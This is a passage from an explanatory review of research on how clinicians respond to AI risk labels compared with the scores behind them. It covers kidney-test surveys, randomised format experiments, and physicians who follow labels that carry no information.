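| PromarkerD | Replace ibuprofen | 0.75 (0.57–0.99) | 1.60 (1.18–2.18) | 1.78 (1.32–2.40) |

The high-risk labels from the two tests had similar effects on the decisions they had in common. Both labels raised the odds of a larger dose of blood pressure drug by almost the same factor, and their intervals for the SGLT2 inhibitor overlap substantially. PromarkerD was the most important attribute in the monitoring decision, accounting for 36% of the relative importance, and the second most important in the other three decisions.

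The low label had significant effects in the PromarkerD survey but not in the KidneyIntelX survey. Both surveys included the SGLT2 decision, for which the low-label estimates were 0.70 and 0.80. A difference that small could easily be chance, so these results are not good evidence that physicians trust one low label and ignore the other. In every row that gives figures for both labels, the low label moved the odds less than the high label did.

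The surveys differ most on the moderate label. It had no clear effect in the KidneyIntelX survey, but in the PromarkerD survey it raised the odds of three of the four decisions, and it increased the odds of replacing ibuprofen nearly as much as a high label did. The recommendations may partly explain this difference. For an intermediate KidneyIntelX result, physicians read a recommendation to consider an SGLT2 inhibitor "if clinically indicated", with no mention of referral.

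A low label cut the odds that physicians would increase monitoring by about half (odds ratio 0.48). Physicians could also choose to keep monitoring the same or decrease it, but they chose to decrease it for only 5% of the profiles, so Fusfeld and colleagues merged those two answers. The odds ratio therefore doesn't show whether a low label led physicians to reduce monitoring.

Before they saw the patients, physicians read that the test had a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 78% and a negative predictive value (the share of patients with a negative result who stay free of the disease) of 98%. Fusfeld and colleagues list no positive predictive value among these figures, although a doctor with a high result would need it most. The other three figures imply that about 10% of patients developed kidney disease and that only about three in ten positive results were right. Few physicians would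 work this out during a 15-minute survey, so some may have taken a high label to be more reliable than it was.

### Who answered and who paid

Few invited physicians took part. Datar and colleagues sent 6,104 invitations and received 401 completed surveys, or 7%. Their reported response rate of 8.8% counts everyone who opened the survey, including 139 physicians who did not qualify. Fusfeld and colleagues sent 7,851 invitations and analysed 400 surveys, or 5%. Physicians who accept a small fee to answer questions about a new kidney test are probably more open to such tests than their colleagues. Almost 98% of respondents to the KidneyIntelX survey said they were at least somewhat likely to order the test.

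Datar and colleagues argue that a conjoint study reduces the temptation to give answers that look good, because physicians judge patients instead of rating the test. That works best when respondents can't tell which attribute the researchers care about, but the KidneyIntelX survey began by telling physicians that its purpose was to learn what they thought of a test for kidney risk. Before showing them any patient profiles, it also asked how they would treat patients at low risk and at increased risk, described Test X, and asked how likely they were to order it. It told them to assume that the FDA had cleared the test, which was not yet true, and that cost was no obstacle.

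RenalytixAI, the maker of KidneyIntelX, paid for the first survey and Proteomics International for the second. The consultancy Boston Healthcare Associates worked on both. Fusfeld and colleagues disclose that employees of Proteomics International helped design the study and decide to publish it, but did not collect or analyse the data. The companies' involvement doesn't make the odds ratios wrong, but it is relevant to what the surveys were designed to find. In an article for market researchers, Fusfeld explains that the company wanted to show physicians and insurers the test's "clinical utility", meaning how much it affects physicians' decisions, and that a conjoint study was quicker and cheaper than a clinical one.

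On that definition, any influence counts as useful. A physician who defers blindly to the label adds as much to the test's clinical utility as one who weighs it carefully. The surveys could not distinguish between them. The patients were invented and had no kidney outcomes to show whether a label was right or wrong, so no response could be counted as a commission or omission error. The physicians also did not give a probability before and after seeing the label, which would have shown whether they moved further than its accuracy supports.

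### Tested patients at Mount Sinai

Clinicians at the Mount Sinai hospitals who received real KidneyIntelX reports acted sooner and more often for patients with higher-risk labels. Tokita and colleagues followed 1,686 tested patients of 75 clinicians for six months. In the table, the first four rows of medians are from before the test, and the last three rows show what happened after it.

| | Low | Intermediate | High |
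|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 804 | 678 | 204 |
| Urine albumin, mg/g | 33 | 104.5 | 720.5 |
| Filtration rate | 61 | 64.5 | 46.5 |
| HbA1c | 7.4% | 8.25% | 8.2% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 137 | 145 | 150.5 |
| Seen within a month | 13% | 43% | 53% |
| New referral within six months | 6% | 12% | 15% |
| Any action within six months | 46% | 61% | 71% |

Clinicians started an SGLT2 inhibitor in 25% of the high-risk group and 7% of the low-risk group (odds ratio 4.56, 95% confidence interval 3.00 to 6.91). The odds of a new referral were 2.49 times as high in the high-risk group, but this figure covers referrals to kidney specialists, diabetes specialists or dietitians, so it is not directly comparable with the survey's. Clinicians were also somewhat more likely to start or change an angiotensin receptor blocker, such as losartan, in the high-risk group (odds ratio 1.65). The result for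 ACE inhibitors, such as lisinopril, was unclear (odds ratio 1.36, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 2.30).

It would be unsafe to attribute these differences to the label, because the upper half of the table shows that the high group was also sicker. Patients in that group had about 22 times as much albumin in their urine as those in the low group, as well as worse filtration, higher blood sugar and higher blood pressure. A good doctor would have seen many of them sooner and treated them more intensively without any test. Tokita and colleagues adjusted the odds ratios for age, sex, race, filtration rate and urine albumin, which deals with part of this problem. They did not adjust for blood sugar, blood pressure or heart failure, each of which can be a reason to prescribe the drugs they counted. Heart failure was twice as common in the high group (8.3% against 4.2%).

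Every patient in the study had the test, so there was no untested group to show what clinicians would have done without it. Clinicians also had help using the label, from a care pathway in each report, a training session, and Renalytix staff who answered questions. The difference in visits was partly due to policy, because the study ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients got in-person visits according to their risk level and those at lower risk were directed to remote appointments.

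Aida Vega, a physician and co-author of the study, gave a different account to Patient Care Online (2023). She thought many of these patients had kidney results that "may not have been salient at all" until an intermediate or high label made doctors want to bring them in. That is plausible for the intermediate group, whose median filtration rate was slightly better than the low group's. It is less plausible for the high group, because half of those patients had a urine albumin above 720, and the PromarkerD survey described 500 as severely increased.

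*Effect of KidneyIntelX DKD Risk Predictions on SGLT2i Prescription Rates* (Robinson, 2025) describes a later analysis by Tokita's group that did include untested patients. Within a year, 30.8% of 3,546 tested patients were using an SGLT2 inhibitor, compared with 19.2% of 933 similar patients who did not take the test until two years later. Among tested patients, 12.3% of those labeled low risk were using one, compared with 46.4% of those labeled moderate risk and 58.2% of those labeled high risk. In the comparison group, use did not rise with the risk label patients later received.

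This is better evidence, because it counts against the idea that doctors would have given the drug to the sickest patients anyway, but it is not conclusive. SGLT2 inhibitors protect the kidneys, so some patients in the comparison group may have got a lower label two years later because they had been taking the drug, which would hide a tendency to prescribe it to the sickest patients. Patients were not randomly assigned to the test, and the two groups may have differed in ways that a few laboratory values don't show. The test also came with a care pathway, so the comparison is between patients in a whole programme and patients outside it.

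Patients with a low-risk label were less likely to use an SGLT2 inhibitor than untested patients. They were presumably healthier on average, but some doctors may also have decided not to prescribe the drug because of the label. It is debatable whether that is good, since guidelines recommend these drugs to slow kidney disease in type 2 diabetes and, as Fusfeld and colleagues point out, doctors already prescribe them too rarely.

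According to CLP Magazine, Renalytix reported in 2026 on a longer follow-up of 2,470 patients at Mount Sinai and a health system in North Carolina, finding lasting improvements in treatment and kidney function over two years. These improvements are weak evidence of the label's effect, because treatment of diabetic kidney disease was changing over the same years.

### Counting the same evidence twice

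A doctor who treats a label as independent confirmation of facts that went into the score counts those facts twice. This is easy to do with the two kidney tests. The KidneyIntelX score uses urine albumin, filtration rate, blood pressure and HbA1c, which are four of the five ordinary facts in the profiles that Datar and colleagues showed to physicians. PromarkerD uses age and filtration rate, which were also in the profiles. Datar and colleagues treat the overlap as an advantage, because the test combines more information than any single measurement provides. That is a fair argument for replacing the doctor's rough estimate with the score, but not for adding the score to an estimate that already includes the same measurements.

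To avoid this, the doctor needs a likelihood ratio from patients with the same albumin, filtration rate and other values as this one. If the score used only those values, all of those patients would get the same label, and the label would add nothing for a doctor who had already weighed the values correctly.

KidneyIntelX does use something else, namely three blood proteins that doctors don't normally measure. An appendix by Datar and colleagues makes it possible to check roughly how much the label adds. It divides the 460 patients in the test's validation cohort into the standard risk groups, which use only filtration rate and urine albumin, and then by label. From those counts, the shares whose kidney function declined were:

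| Standard risk group | All patients | With a low label | With a high label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately increased | 18% (49 of 272) | 10% (14 of 146) | 56% (14 of 25) |
| High | 26% (36 of 141) | 10% (6 of 59) | 58% (18 of 31) |
| Very high | 40% (19 of 47) | 0% (0 of 7) | 75% (15 of 20) |

The label clearly separates patients whom the standard risk groups put together. In the middle row, a doctor who knew only the risk group would estimate a 26% chance of decline, and a high label should raise that to 58%. A doctor who ignored the overlap between the label and the risk group, and used the whole cohort's likelihood ratio of about 5.5, would arrive at 66%. This double counting adds about eight percentage points in the middle row, about four in the bottom row and almost none in the top row.

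The error looks fairly small for this test, though some cells contain very few patients. It could well be larger in practice, because doctors see the exact measurements, which are more informative than a broad risk group, and also know the patient's blood pressure and HbA1c. The more doctors infer from this information themselves, the less the label adds.

Neither survey shows whether physicians allowed for this. A careful physician would respond less to a high label that merely reflects a very abnormal albumin result than to one that the visible facts do not explain. Datar and colleagues calculated a single odds ratio for the high label across all patients, which averages over such differences. They also varied the attributes in their profiles independently, so about one in nine profiles should have combined a filtration rate near 80 with a urine albumin near 15. The test is not meant for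 patients like that.

### Nephrologists with and without a predicted risk

A randomised survey of nephrologists is a cleaner test of how predictions affect decisions, although it used percentages instead of labels. In *Nephrologist’s Perceptions of Risk of Severe Chronic Kidney Disease and Outpatient Follow-up*, Acharya, Scory and colleagues (2025) asked 203 nephrologists, mostly in Britain, Canada and the United States, about 12 hypothetical patients. Each patient had been in hospital with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to lasting damage. The nephrologists rated how likely they were to recommend a follow-up appointment with a specialist, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely would).

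106 of them, chosen at random, also saw each patient's predicted risk of severe chronic kidney disease within a year, which ranged from 4% to 70%. The other 97 saw the same patients without the prediction. The table shows how often each group gave a rating of 5 or more.

| Predicted risk | Risk shown | Risk not shown | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 39.7% | 58.1% | 0.35 (0.16–0.74) |
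| 10–19% | 54.6% | 60.1% | 0.76 (0.39–1.47) |
| 20–49% | 68.9% | 69.5% | 1.10 (0.54–2.24) |
| 50% or more | 84.2% | 77.0% | 2.21 (1.02–4.75) |

Nephrologists who saw the number were less likely to follow up patients at the lowest risk and more likely to follow up those at the highest, with no clear difference in between. From the lowest risk band to the highest, the average rating rose by 2.05 points among those who saw the number and by only 0.86 points among those who didn't. The number very likely caused this difference, because nephrologists were randomly assigned to see it or not, and both groups read the same descriptions.

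It did so without adding any facts about the patients. The patients were invented, so the model could use only the information in the vignettes: age, sex, earlier kidney function, urine albumin, severity of the injury and kidney function at discharge. A nephrologist who had already weighed these factors perfectly would have had no reason to change a rating.

The nephrologists may have been right to change their ratings, since few people can combine six measurements into an accurate probability in their head. A nephrologist who would have guessed 25% and then reads that a validated model gives 5% is justified in moving most of the way to 5%. A nephrologist would be double counting if they had already put the risk at 60%, read that the model also gives 60%, took this as a second opinion, and became surer than either estimate supports. The follow-up ratings can't show which of these happened,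 because the survey did not ask the nephrologists for their own estimates of the risk. Their ratings varied little when they did not see the model's number, which suggests that many of them gave too little weight to the facts they had, though they may also have had reasons for follow-up other than the risk of severe disease.

This survey avoids several weaknesses of the test makers' studies. Public bodies in Canada paid for it, and Acharya and colleagues state that the funders had no part in the design or analysis. The prediction came without a table of recommended actions. But only 260 of 8,295 nephrologists responded (3.1%), and 57 of those dropped out before randomisation. The survey also contained no deliberately wrong predictions, so it can't show how nephrologists would have responded to a figure of 5% for a patient who was obviously in danger.

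Like the two conjoint studies, this study records what doctors say they would do, which in this field often differs greatly from what happens. Acharya and colleagues cite an earlier Canadian survey in which nephrologists recommended follow-up much more often than patients received it. In Alberta, only 21% of patients with existing kidney disease and 9% of those without it saw a nephrologist after a hospital stay with acute kidney injury. Acharya and colleagues describe the shift in ratings as better alignment between follow-up and risk. Whether this shift would also help patients is unknown, because trials of specialist follow-up have so far been too small to show a benefit.

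## Whether a category sways clinicians more than the number behind it

Researchers do not know whether clinicians respond more strongly to a risk label than to the score behind it. A direct test would run one AI tool on a set of patients, randomly assign clinicians to see either the score or the label, and compare their decisions. No published trial appears to have done this with a real clinical AI tool. The closest experiment used three invented lung cancer patients and an imaginary algorithm. The format of the algorithm's output changed how accurately oncologists estimated survival, but not what they decided to do.

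The format effect is the change in decisions from showing a category instead of the number behind it, when the prediction stays the same. It is separate from the effect of learning the prediction in the first place. The surveys of the two kidney tests compared a label with no test, so physicians who saw "high" also learned something new about the patient. The nephrologist survey compared a percentage with no percentage. Neither design included a group that got the same prediction in the other format.

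Even a rational clinician would sometimes decide differently with a label than with the score, because the label contains less information. A label can also change how people react to the same information, for instance because a red "high" looks alarming or sounds like an instruction. Researchers can calculate how much information is lost with simple arithmetic, but they need experiments to find out how people react.

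### What a cut-off discards

With Stanford's cut-off of 65, a patient who scores 64 sets off no alert and a patient who scores 66 does, although their risks are almost the same. A patient who scores 95 is in much more danger than the patient who scores 66 but sets off the same alert.

The kidney test KidneyIntelX shows how far a label can distort a clinician's estimate of risk. Its high label starts at a predicted risk of about 30%. In the validation cohort, kidney function declined in 22% of patients labelled intermediate and 61% of those labelled high. A doctor who knew these rates but saw only the label would estimate a 22% risk for a patient with a predicted risk of 29%, who is labelled intermediate, and a 61% risk for a patient at 31%, who is labelled high. The doctor's estimates would differ by 39 percentage points, although the predicted risks differ by only two. The doctor would also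 estimate 61% for a patient whose predicted risk was 90%. Mount Sinai's reports include a score out of 100 as well, but this doesn't solve the problem because the score isn't the predicted risk, and a score of 90 corresponds to a risk of only about 30%.

Losing the number does no harm if the clinician has a single decision to make, would base it only on whether the risk is above a certain level, and the cut-off is set at that level. It matters when the clinician has information that the model lacks. A nurse who finds a patient grey and confused should call for help even if the score is 64, just below the cut-off. If a patient looks well, that might be reassuring at a score of 66 but not at 95, and a nurse who sees only the alert can't tell the two scores apart.

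The choice between a category and a number also matters when clinicians have different thresholds for acting. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) asked 58 glaucoma specialists about 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure. They used each doctor's answers to estimate the five-year risk of glaucoma at which the doctor was equally likely to recommend treatment or advise against it. The most common thresholds were between 10% and 20%, but the average was 23%, and some doctors would have treated nearly everyone or nearly no one. Boland and Lehmann assumed very high thresholds for the three doctors who never recommended treatment, which raised the average. Even so, a doctor whose threshold is 30% could not tell from a "high risk" label that starts at 15% whether a patient's risk was above 30%.

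Such variation can also be a reason for a hospital to agree on a shared threshold. If two doctors treat the same patient differently only because one is more cautious by temperament, a shared threshold could make care more consistent. The hospital can set one and still show the number, so this isn't a reason to replace the number with a label.

### When the label and the full prediction agree

A similar loss occurs when an AI tool considers several diagnoses and reports only the most likely one. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) calls this "hardening" the prediction. In its invented example, a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest discomfort, and the tool reports only the cause it rates most likely, gastroesophageal disease (acid reflux). The last column of the table shows how many deaths or cardiac arrests each cause would account for among 1,000 patients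 with the same output.

| Cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest in 30 days | Events per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal disease | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 20 |

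The events add up to about 56 per 1,000, a risk of 5.57%. A clinician who saw only "reflux" and looked up its risk would find 0.1%. The tool may be right that reflux is the most likely cause, but the patient still has a substantial risk.

Humpherys and Jones distinguish two errors. The first is that the label omits the probability of every other diagnosis. In another of their examples, a tool gives two patients a 70% probability of the same mild condition. If the remaining 30% belongs to another mild condition, the risk is 1.3%, but if it belongs to a deadly one, the risk is 27.7%. The second error is to assume that patients the tool labels with reflux have the same risk as patients who really have it. The labelled group does worse because it includes patients whose heart attacks and dissections the tool missed.

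A hospital can correct clinicians' mistaken estimates of the risk a label implies by tracking and reporting how often patients with that label have the predicted outcome. KidneyIntelX's developers, for example, published the share of each risk group whose kidney function declined. These rates are averages, so they don't show how risk differs among patients with the same label.

Their breast imaging example shows when the loss would change a decision. Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS, in which category 3 means "probably benign", with a cancer risk of no more than about 2%, and category 4A means low suspicion, with a risk of 2% to 10%. Suppose an AI tool gives a scan a 70% probability of being category 3 and a 30% probability of being 4A, and the cancer risks in those categories are 1% and 6%. The patient's risk is then:

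0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.5%

The tool would report "probably benign" (category 3) for a patient whose risk is above the limit for that category. The risk falls to 2% only when the tool gives category 3 a probability of at least 80%.

Humpherys and Jones derive a simple check from this. The label can misstate the risk by at most:

(1 − probability of the reported category) × (largest gap in risk between that category and any other)

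If the reported category's risk is further from the threshold for acting than the possible error, the label and the full set of probabilities must lead to the same decision. In the example, the possible error is 0.30 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points, but the 1% risk of category 3 is only one point below the 2% threshold, so the label is not safe to use alone. If the tool were 90% sure, the possible error would be 0.5 points, and the label would be enough to make the decision.

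A label based on a single risk score is enough for a clinician to act on if every score it covers falls on the same side of the clinician's threshold. KidneyIntelX's intermediate label covers predicted risks from about 6% to 30%. The label is enough for a doctor who refers patients above 30%, but a doctor who refers above 15% would need the score to know which of these patients to refer.

Probabilities can also mislead clinicians if a tool is used where a category is more or less common than in its training data. Suppose 10% of the scans used to train the breast imaging tool were category 4A, but 40% of a clinic's scans are. Humpherys and Jones calculate that a 30% probability of category 4A should then become 72%, which raises the cancer risk from 2.5% to 4.6%. A clinician couldn't tell from the 2.5% alone that it was too low. They also show that a weighted average can be less accurate than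 a well-chosen label if the patient's own findings make a condition more or less dangerous than usual. All their patients are hypothetical, and they say that researchers still need to test whether clinicians make better decisions with probabilities.

### Experiments that changed the presentation

*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing a label with a number. In the study, 51 American oncologists read case descriptions of three patients with advanced lung cancer. For each patient, they estimated survival in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss wishes for future treatment (advance care planning). They then read the same case again with an added sentence presented as the output of a machine-learning algorithm.

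For one patient, the sentence gave a range, such as 18 to 24 months. For another, it gave a category, such as an intermediate prognosis compared with the doctor's other patients. For the third, it gave both. Parikh and colleagues randomly assigned the formats to the patients. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of the figure from a published prognostic index, which they had adjusted for newer treatments.

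| What the oncologist saw | Accurate estimates (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Case only | 54.9% (47.0–62.8) |
| Case and category | 56.8% (43.5–70.2) |
| Case and range in months | 82.3% (71.8–92.8) |
| Case, category and range | 88.2% (79.5–96.9) |

The category barely helped, but the design made this result likely. Parikh and colleagues centred each range on the figure they scored answers against, so any oncologist who repeated what they were shown was bound to be right. The label "intermediate" gave them no number of months to repeat. The categories also ranked patients against the doctor's own patients, whereas most risk labels come from a fixed cut-off. The experiment therefore shows that a category is a poor way to tell someone a number, not that categories lead to worse decisions.

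The decisions hardly changed in any format. After seeing the algorithm's output, oncologists changed 1.3% of their answers on advance care planning and 0.7% of those on palliative care. Guidelines recommend both for all three patients, and most oncologists had already recommended them. They had also answered the same questions moments before, which may have made them reluctant to change. Still, only 43% had recommended palliative care for the patient with the best prognosis, so many could have switched to recommending it. With only 51 doctors, the study could easily have missed a small effect of format.

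A much larger trial found that format can change treatment decisions, although it compared several ways of showing numbers and did not involve AI. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015) invented a disease so that doctors could not rely on prior knowledge. The 874 doctors, nearly all in Britain, read about a woman who had a 50% chance of having the disease before she tested positive on a blood test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The positive result has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises her probability of disease to 86%.

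All the doctors read a short text with the test's accuracy figures. Three of the four randomly assigned groups also got a diagram, which was a nomogram (a chart on which the reader draws a line from the probability of disease before the test to the probability after it), a curve that shows the probability after the test for any probability before it, or a tree that sorts 1,000 patients by disease and test result.

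| Display | Gave the right probability | Would treat |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.8% | 55.7% |
| Text and nomogram | 25.8% | 57.7% |
| Text and curve | 39.9% | 65.1% |
| Text and tree | 35.3% | 64.3% |

The facts were the same in every group, so the differences in treatment come from the format or from chance. Compared with text alone, the curve multiplied the odds of treatment by 1.49 (95% interval 1.02 to 2.16) and the tree by 1.43 (0.98 to 2.08). When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for the probability each doctor had given, these figures fell to 0.99 for the curve and 1.28 for the tree. The curve therefore seems to have changed treatment by changing what doctors believed about the patient.

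Even with the best display, six in ten doctors got the probability wrong. A risk score that is already a probability spares them the calculation, but small differences in wording can still affect their decisions. According to *Communicating Violence Risk*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found in 2000 that clinicians were more likely to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than if they read "20% likely". Both phrases give the same information, so the difference came from the format. The result of any trial comparing labels with numbers would therefore depend on how the researchers wrote the numbers.

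The number also has to fit the task. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people, more than half of them dermatologists, to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from a state-of-the-art neural network. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the network showed a probability for each diagnosis, but did not improve when it showed only the probability that the lesion was malignant. This is unsurprising, since a single probability of malignancy doesn't distinguish one harmless lesion from another. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that this probability might be more useful for deciding whether to do a biopsy.

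The participants seem to have used the ranking and the probabilities together. When they changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the one the network ranked first, and they switched more often when the network gave that diagnosis a much higher probability than their original one. A diagnosis with a very low probability was probably also a poor match for the image, which may have given them another reason to switch. No group saw the top diagnosis without its probability, so the experiment can't show what the numbers added.

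### When the output recommends an action

Many risk labels come with a recommended action, and the recommendation can have its own effect. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this with 438 clinicians in the United States and Canada. The clinicians read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency and decided whether to send medical help or the police. They were to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

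Some clinicians got a recommendation, such as to call the police. Others got only a flag for risk of violence. Both are categories, and both came from GPT-2, an early language model. Half of the clinicians with AI advice got it from a version that Adam and colleagues had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The table shows how much the advice raised the odds that clinicians would call the police.

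| AI model | Recommendation: odds ratio (95% interval) | Flag: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Clinicians followed recommendations much more than flags, and the difference is clearest for the biased model. When that model made recommendations, their decisions also became biased. Their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, compared with 1.12 times when the model only raised flags. The intervals for these two figures overlap substantially (1.06 to 2.25 and 0.76 to 1.65), so the evidence that flags prevented the bias is weaker than the evidence that clinicians followed them less.

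Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive flags leave clinicians enough freedom to correct a model's mistakes, which is an advantage when the model is bad. But clinicians also appear to have followed the unbiased model's flags less than its recommendations, and with an accurate tool that would lead them to miss more warnings. The experiment tested the effect of adding an instruction to a category. No group saw a probability, so the results do not show the effect of replacing a number with a category.

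*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers a theory of why a recommendation might have this extra influence. They assume that people feel worse about a wrong decision if they made it against the algorithm's advice. A doctor might fear an audit or a complaint after overruling a high-risk warning. People also tend to feel losses more keenly than gains, and may measure losses from the recommended action.

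The effect on decisions follows from the formula for choosing a cut-off, F/(F + M), where F is the harm of a needless response and M is the harm of a missed event. Now add an extra personal cost, B, for a miss after a high label, and another, C, for a needless response after a low label. The thresholds become:

after a high label: F / (F + M + B)

after a low label: (F + C) / (F + C + M)

Suppose F is 1 and M is 9, so the right threshold is 10%. If B is 10, a high label lowers the threshold to 5%. If C is 1, a low label raises it to about 18%. A doctor who has examined the patient and, taking the high label into account, puts the risk at 7% would now respond, although responding at 7% does more harm than good. After a low label, the same doctor would not respond to a patient with a 15% risk, although that patient needs attention.

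In this example the doctor's probability estimates are reasonable, but the label changes how much risk the doctor will accept. A researcher who only compared those estimates with Bayes' rule would miss this, so an experiment that looks for over-reliance needs to record decisions as well as probabilities.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if people are afraid to overrule one kind of recommendation, the algorithm should make it less often. They also suggest having the algorithm withhold its recommendation when it is unsure, so that clinicians can use their own information without fear of contradicting it. They do not think showing a score alone removes the problem, because a doctor may read a high score as a recommendation to test. A score should sway a doctor less than a label if the doctor isn't sure what the score recommends, but this prediction is untested.

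The hotline experiment is consistent with this theory but does not confirm it. Its participants were answering an online survey and had no reason to fear an audit, so fear of blame is an unlikely explanation. They may have felt the loss more keenly because they had gone against advice. They may also have found "call the police" easier to act on than a warning about violence, which left them to decide what to do.

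### Why a designer might hide the number on purpose

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) argue in *Calibrated Coarsening* that people can make better decisions with a category than with the number behind it, even though the category contains less information. Their theory starts from the fact that people often give a prediction too much or too little weight.

Suppose a doctor should treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 30%, but distrusts the tool and treats only when it shows more than 50%. The doctor then leaves patients between 30% and 50% untreated. If the tool instead reports only whether the risk is above or below 30%, the doctor can't tell a patient at 35% from one at 80%. If patients above the cut-off have an average risk of 60%, the doctor will probably treat them all, including those between 30% and 50%.

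This can also help a doctor who trusts the tool too much. Suppose the doctor treats anyone above 20%. The message "below 30%" groups patients at 25% with many safer ones, so the doctor rightly leaves them untreated. In both cases, the category combines scores the doctor handles badly with scores the doctor handles well.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the full score is best for someone who weighs it perfectly. For anyone else, some two-way split does better, provided the designer knows what that person thinks of the case before seeing the tool's output. Designers rarely know this, so Dreyfuss and Hoong propose putting the cut-off at the score where a sensible person would start to act if they had only the score, which should usually come close to the best split. For a predicted probability, that cut-off is again F/(F + M).

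They tested the rule on 149 American loan specialists. Each judged 50 real loan applications: ten without AI, ten with the full score and ten with each of three yes-or-no signals. Specialists earned a small reward for each correct decision. Wrongly approving a loan cost as much as wrongly refusing one, so the right cut-off was a 50% chance of repayment.

| AI output | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
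| None | 68% |
| Full score | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The signal with the right cut-off beat the full score by four percentage points, or about three after Dreyfuss and Hoong allowed for differences between the applications. It also cut the time per application by about three seconds, or 7%. The signals with the wrong cut-offs were no better than having no AI.

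This is the best experimental evidence here that a category can be better than a number, but it may not apply to medicine. The AI was given all the information in the loan application, and the specialists could have got 82% right by following it every time, so anything that made them follow it more was likely to help. A clinician at the bedside often knows things that the model was not given, and a category makes it harder to combine that knowledge with the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which people checking facts did no better with coarser AI predictions than with the full ones.

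The cut-off also has to suit the decision, and Stanford, Duke and the makers of KidneyIntelX did not choose theirs by starting from the risk at which a clinician should act. If the loan results hold in medicine, some labels in use could be leaving out information without improving decisions.

Categories are quick to read, and a hospital can attach an action to each one, so a nurse with many patients does not have to work out what a score of 66 requires. But according to *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*, professionals who assess the risk of violence can interpret the word "high" very differently from one another, although people misread numbers as well.

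One compromise is to show both the category and the number. The oncologists who saw a category and a range did at least as well as those who saw only the range. But a doctor who distrusts the tool could again see that the patient's risk was only 35% and not treat them.

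## What clinicians do when the label is wrong

When researchers plant wrong categories in an AI tool's output, clinicians follow many of them, including some that contradict the evidence in front of them. The most striking figures probably overstate how many of these errors the AI causes, because the experiments behind them did not measure how clinicians do on the same cases without it. Most of the experiments also used diagnoses, which are right or wrong for each patient. Mistaken risk labels are harder to notice, because a risk label can be sound even if the patient never has the predicted event.

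### Physicians who saw the evidence and kept the belief

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians wrong labels and then showed them what happened to each patient. They used an online survey platform to recruit people who worked as doctors. They analysed the answers of 105 physicians in a first experiment, with an average of 13 years in practice, and 118 in a second, with an average of 11. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug that was still in development. An AI had supposedly sorted the patients into those with high and low sensitivity to the drug. The physicians learned nothing else about the AI or the patients.

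Each physician saw 60 patients in random order, 30 with each label. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for patients with each label, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

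| | Experiment 1, high label | Experiment 1, low label | Experiment 2, high label | Experiment 2, low label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the low label harmed patients. At these rates, a physician leaves about 13 of the 30 patients with a low label untreated, and the drug would have raised each one's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. This means that six or seven of each physician's low-label patients stay ill when the drug would have worked, compared with one or two of those with a high label. In the second experiment, the high label led physicians to give more patients a useless drug.

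After the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI's classification from 1 (very unreliable) to 5 (very reliable). The average was 3.65, between neutral and somewhat reliable, even though the classification had given no information about any of the 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues found no sign that physicians who trusted the AI more followed its labels more, as they had expected. Physicians' general attitudes to AI made no clear difference either. Clinicians' stated trust in a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how much they use it. Vinas and colleagues dropped these questions from the second experiment, so there is no reliability rating for the AI whose labels went with the useless drug.

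### Why feedback did not correct the belief

The physicians' choices affected the evidence they saw. The table shows roughly what an average physician would have seen, calculated from the treatment and recovery rates.

| | Treated | Recovered with the drug | Not treated | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, high label | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Experiment 1, low label | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
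| Experiment 2, high label | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Experiment 2, low label | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

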